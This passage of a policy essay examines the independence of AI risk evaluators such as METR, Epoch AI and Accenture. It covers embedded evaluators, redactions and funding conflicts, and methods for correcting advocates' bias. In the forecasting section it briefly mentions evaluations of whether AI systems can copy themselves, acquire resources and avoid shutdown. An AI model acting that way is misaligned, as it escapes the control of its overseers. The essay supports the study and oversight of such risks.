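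METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that the organization takes no payment for its risk assessments, but that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and let it use them for free, including for research and engineering. A company that disliked a report could withdraw both.

Epoch AI, which accepts money from large AI developers, has had a harder time showing its independence. OpenAI paid it to create FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems for testing AI models, and had access to most of the problems. Epoch didn't disclose the funding until December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced a high score on the test. Epoch later said that its contract had prevented earlier disclosure and that it should have negotiated harder. No evidence has emerged that Epoch changed a result to please OpenAI, and the money paid for a useful test. A group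 that takes company money could avoid much of this trouble by refusing any contract that keeps the funding secret.

The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published policy on donations from developers' staff. They may apply strict rules in private, but outsiders can't tell. Publishing a rule takes little effort and gives an organisation something to cite when someone offers a large donation.

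None of these rules covers friendship. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) answers "No", partly by quoting METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also shares a research centre with some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to step aside. METR could move offices and keep close friends of Anthropic's staff off its Anthropic work, but in such a small field it might lose some of its best evaluators.

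An organisation that refuses money also loses income unless another funder replaces it. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, call sustained funding from outside the industry the most powerful structural step towards independent monitoring. Reserves can help too. In the earlier example, an evaluator with a $10 million budget stood to lose $3.5 million a year after publishing a damaging report. A reserve of $7 million would cover that loss for two years while it looked for other donors. But outside donors also have preferences, and a pause campaign that takes no industry money can still depend on people who want a pause.

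### Evaluators inside the companies

Some evidence about AI models exists only inside the companies that build them, so an evaluator who works from outside may learn too little. Embedded evaluators work inside a company with access like an employee's, but another organisation employs them. Their value depends heavily on what they are allowed to publish.

METR (2026) disclosed in its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two people familiar with the talks who said that both companies had sought significant control over publication. The companies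 feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals, and one proposal was for company staff to watch the evaluators at work.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work inside the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees get office space, equipment, and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. It also reports that Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require redactions in categories set beforehand, and that Anthropic decides what falls into those categories.

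The first report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared three weeks later and examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster, which is plausible given the subject. METR had the right to disclose how far its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss.

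By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that, except where noted, the companies had withheld nothing else important to its conclusions. The embedded team had closer access, but readers could check less of its reasoning, and much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations. A legislator therefore has to take METR's word for more, which makes METR's friendships and its reliance on access more relevant.

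Even so, the right to announce redactions is valuable. Without it, readers couldn't tell whether a report's evidence was weak or the company had removed the strong evidence. Evaluators can also show how a company's response changed their verdict. In May, METR (2026) published its original review of part of an Anthropic risk report alongside an updated review that accounted for changes METR expected Anthropic to make. It also explained how the two reviews differed, so readers could judge whether the new verdict was too generous.

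OpenAI also committed to embedded evaluators in September, and they could face similar disputes over redactions. A company might also ask an evaluator to delay a report, which can matter as much as a redaction. If a warning arrives two months after a model's release, a legislator may still learn from it, but customers will already have been using the model.

Anthropic has also hired a commercial evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying for the work, although the company admits that pooled or government funding would be better.

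Accenture doesn't depend on Anthropic's fee, though being paid might make it seem more compromised than METR. Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, that would be $200 million a year over five years, or about 0.3 per cent of the firm's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. Accenture's larger conflict is that it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. A finding that companies should stop deploying the best models could cost it far more than losing one client would.

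### Letting someone else choose the evaluator

A company that chooses its own evaluator can avoid strict ones. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks could take a mortgage security to another credit rating agency if the first refused to give it a top rating. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to prevent this in AI, where licensed bodies of experts would check AI systems. The law would make AI companies pay into a common fund, whose administrator would choose the evaluator and pay for completed work regardless of the verdict or the number of faults found. Evaluators could also report that a company had supplied too little evidence, so it couldn't pass by withholding information.

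Economists have tested a similar system for pollution audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired and paid their own auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues assigned auditors to a randomly chosen group of factories. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The assigned auditors were 80 per cent less likely than other auditors to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited cut pollution.

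The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the fund contributed. A second reading can expose a false chimney reading, but AI evaluations are harder to recheck because two honest evaluators can disagree about whether a model is dangerous. Creating such a fund also requires a law. California enacted a framework in September 2026 that lets verification organisations seek official recognition, but it doesn't require any AI company to use them.

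Changing the source of funding won't remove ideological conflicts of interest. Kalkar and colleagues think disclosure and recusal can manage financial conflicts, for example by keeping people off an evaluation if they or their close relatives own shares in the company. They find political and ideological conflicts "harder to identify and contain" and call for more research. An official can't look up whether an evaluator would lose friends by concluding that a model is safe, as she could with share ownership.

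As a partial safeguard, Kalkar and colleagues would require evaluators to state their value judgements and keep a record linking each finding to the evidence. A critic who distrusts an evaluator's politics could then look for the step where politics might have influenced a finding. Kalkar and colleagues have a stake in this too, because they want evaluation to cover everyday uses of AI as well as catastrophic risks, which would create more work for organisations like theirs.

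### Forecasting from comparable cases

An advocate whose funding creates no conflict of interest may still be too hopeful about her own plan. The standard remedy for the planning fallacy is reference class forecasting, in which a planner starts from how similar projects turned out and only then considers what is special about hers. This reduces the influence of her hopes on the estimate, whether they come from her rewards or from ordinary optimism.

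For more than twenty years, the British Treasury has told officials to add an adjustment for optimism to the estimated cost of public projects. In 2004 Bent Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI calculated adjustments for transport projects from the records of past ones. By their figures, a rail planner who accepts a 50 per cent chance of going over budget should add 40 per cent to her estimate, and one who accepts only a 20 per cent chance should add 57 per cent.

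One early use of the method was on a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. The basic estimate was £255 million, and a 57 per cent adjustment raised it to £400 million. The line that opened in 2014, on a partly different route, cost £776 million. Although the comparison is rough, the adjustment seems to have been in the right direction but too small. Planners can also game the method. The Treasury lets them reduce the adjustment if they show that they have managed the risks, and they can be too optimistic about how well they have done so.

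In AI policy, choosing the cases is the hardest part. The director might compare a pause with the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out nearly all the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. A lobbyist might choose the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union signed and then violated with a huge secret programme. They could reduce this problem by agreeing on rules for which treaties count before looking at how each turned out.

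Even an agreed list of treaties may leave the chance of compliance very uncertain. Suppose countries fully complied with three of the 12 treaties on the list. The best simple estimate of the chance is then 25 per cent, the level at which a pause became safe in the earlier example. But with so few cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 5 to 57 per cent. The list would be strong evidence against an advocate's estimate of 90 per cent, but it couldn't settle a dispute over whether the chance is 20 or 30 per cent.

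### Committing in advance

Advocates can also commit to how they will judge evidence before they see it. Medical researchers do this when they register a trial's main outcome in advance, which stops them from choosing whichever outcome looks best afterwards. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large trials on heart disease funded by a US public agency. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit on their main outcome. After 2000, when researchers had to register that outcome, only 2 of 25 did. The drop is very large, though registration wasn't randomly assigned and better standard treatment may have made new benefits harder to find.

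A campaign can write down which result would make it drop a policy. This commitment is easy to write but can be painful to honour, and a group that controls its own commitment can rewrite it, as Anthropic did with its Responsible Scaling Policy. The commitment is stronger if an outsider keeps a copy and decides whether the result has occurred.

Some beliefs don't fit this method. A campaigner who opposes open weights because one release might cause a catastrophe can't wait for a catastrophe to test her belief. She can commit to a smaller test instead, such as whether people using an open-weight model are better at planning a harmless stand-in for a weapon than people using a search engine.

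### Designing a test with an opponent

Daniel Kahneman promoted the term "adversarial collaboration" for a study that opponents design together, agreeing beforehand on what each result would mean. Each side has a reason to catch choices that would favour the other. A neutral person usually settles disputes about the design.

Adversarial collaboration has resolved some disagreements. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that day-to-day happiness stopped rising above an income of about $75,000 a year. Matthew Killingsworth later found that it kept rising. In 2023 Killingsworth and Kahneman published a joint analysis, with Barbara Mellers as the neutral party. They found that happiness levelled off only among roughly the least happy fifth of people.

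Other collaborations have ended without either side changing its mind. Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig ran joint experiments on errors in judging probability, again with Mellers as arbiter, and still disagreed about what the results meant. Results published in 2025 from a large collaboration on two theories of consciousness challenged important predictions of both, but the theories' supporters didn't abandon them.

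The Forecasting Research Institute tried the method on AI risk in a project it reported in 2024, with 22 participants, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent in the worried group and 0.12 per cent among the sceptics. After weeks of discussion, neither side had moved much towards the other.

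They also looked for questions that would be answered before 2030 and could change their minds. One of the best was whether an evaluator such as METR would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The participants expected the answer to narrow their gap of roughly twenty percentage points by only about one. Most of the sceptics were skilled general forecasters with no obvious stake in AI, so incentive bias probably doesn't explain most of their side of the disagreement. The two groups were much closer on the broader question of severe harm over the next thousand years, which the sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance and the worried group 40.

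A narrower dispute might work better. Suppose the pause director expects inspectors to find 80 per cent of hidden computing clusters, and a lobbyist expects them to find 30 per cent. They agree on a trial in which an independent team hides ten clusters. Finding seven would be about 22 times as likely under the director's estimate as under the lobbyist's. Finding five would be about four times as likely under the lobbyist's estimate as under the director's. One trial could therefore change an honest observer's mind about detection, though not about whether a pause is worth having.

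The main drawbacks are lost time and control, because both sides have to agree on the details and either can stall if it fears losing. A campaigner may also hesitate to make an opponent look respectable.

### Arguing the other side

Debaters come to believe the side they have to argue, so advocates might counteract this bias by arguing the opposite side. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, tested this idea by randomly assigning 203 people, mostly students, to defend either their own position or the opposite one on divisive policies such as limits on abortion. Some debated in an anonymous online chat, and others only wrote a statement. To win, participants had to give the better argument and convince judges that they believed it.

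People who argued the side opposite their own moved towards it by 0.91 standard deviations after writing and 0.51 after debating. The shift was smaller but still present two to six weeks later. People the judges rated highly didn't move more than others. Participants also felt warmer towards people who disagreed with them, but among those who only wrote, this effect was no longer detectable at the later check.

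Writing seemed to have a stronger effect, but the researchers ran all the debates before the writing sessions, and only 52 people did the writing. The students also had no jobs or donors that depended on their answers. Moving towards an opponent's view didn't necessarily make them more accurate, since anyone who was right at the start would have moved away from the truth.

The exercise is probably most useful to an advocate as a way to find arguments she has neglected. Listing weaknesses helped the negotiators in Babcock and colleagues' experiment in a similar way. A real opponent may help more than a colleague playing one. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that people who met a genuine dissenter had more original thoughts than people who met someone playing devil's advocate.

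### What a small group, a funder and a policymaker could adopt

The pause campaign, with its fifteen staff, can't replace its donors quickly, but it can publish their names and its rule for refusing gifts, and state beside each recommendation who would gain from it. It could also ask new analysts to write down their estimates in their first week, before they have spent months among convinced colleagues. Before releasing a report, it could pay a critic to look for omissions, then publish the criticism with the report. Two days of a critic's time at $1,000 a day would cost $2,000, which even a small group can usually afford.

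A funder can make it easier for a group to change its mind, for example by promising another year's money to any group that publicly reverses its position. If a group costs $2 million a year to fund and has a 5 per cent chance of reversing in any year, the promise costs an average of $100,000 a year. The funder could also give small grants to people who leave an organisation because they no longer believe in its policy. To encourage joint tests, it could pay both sides the same amount whatever the result. Its grant officers should step aside from decisions about any group that evaluates the employer of a close friend or partner. A drawback of these measures is that donors may end up paying for some conclusions they dislike.

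A policymaker can compel things that the others can only request, such as a disclosure like RAND's from every witness. Her staff could summarise each disclosure privately so that nobody feels pressure to be polite. She could then hear from an opponent who has read the same report. Cain and colleagues (2011) found that people discounted biased advice better when they saw it next to unbiased advice, so a neutral specialist would be a useful third witness if she can find one.

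She could also write a law that makes AI companies pay for evaluators they don't choose. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them. She should read the proposal, since few people know more about the practical problems than Anthropic does, and ask METR and a critic of METR what the proposal leaves out.
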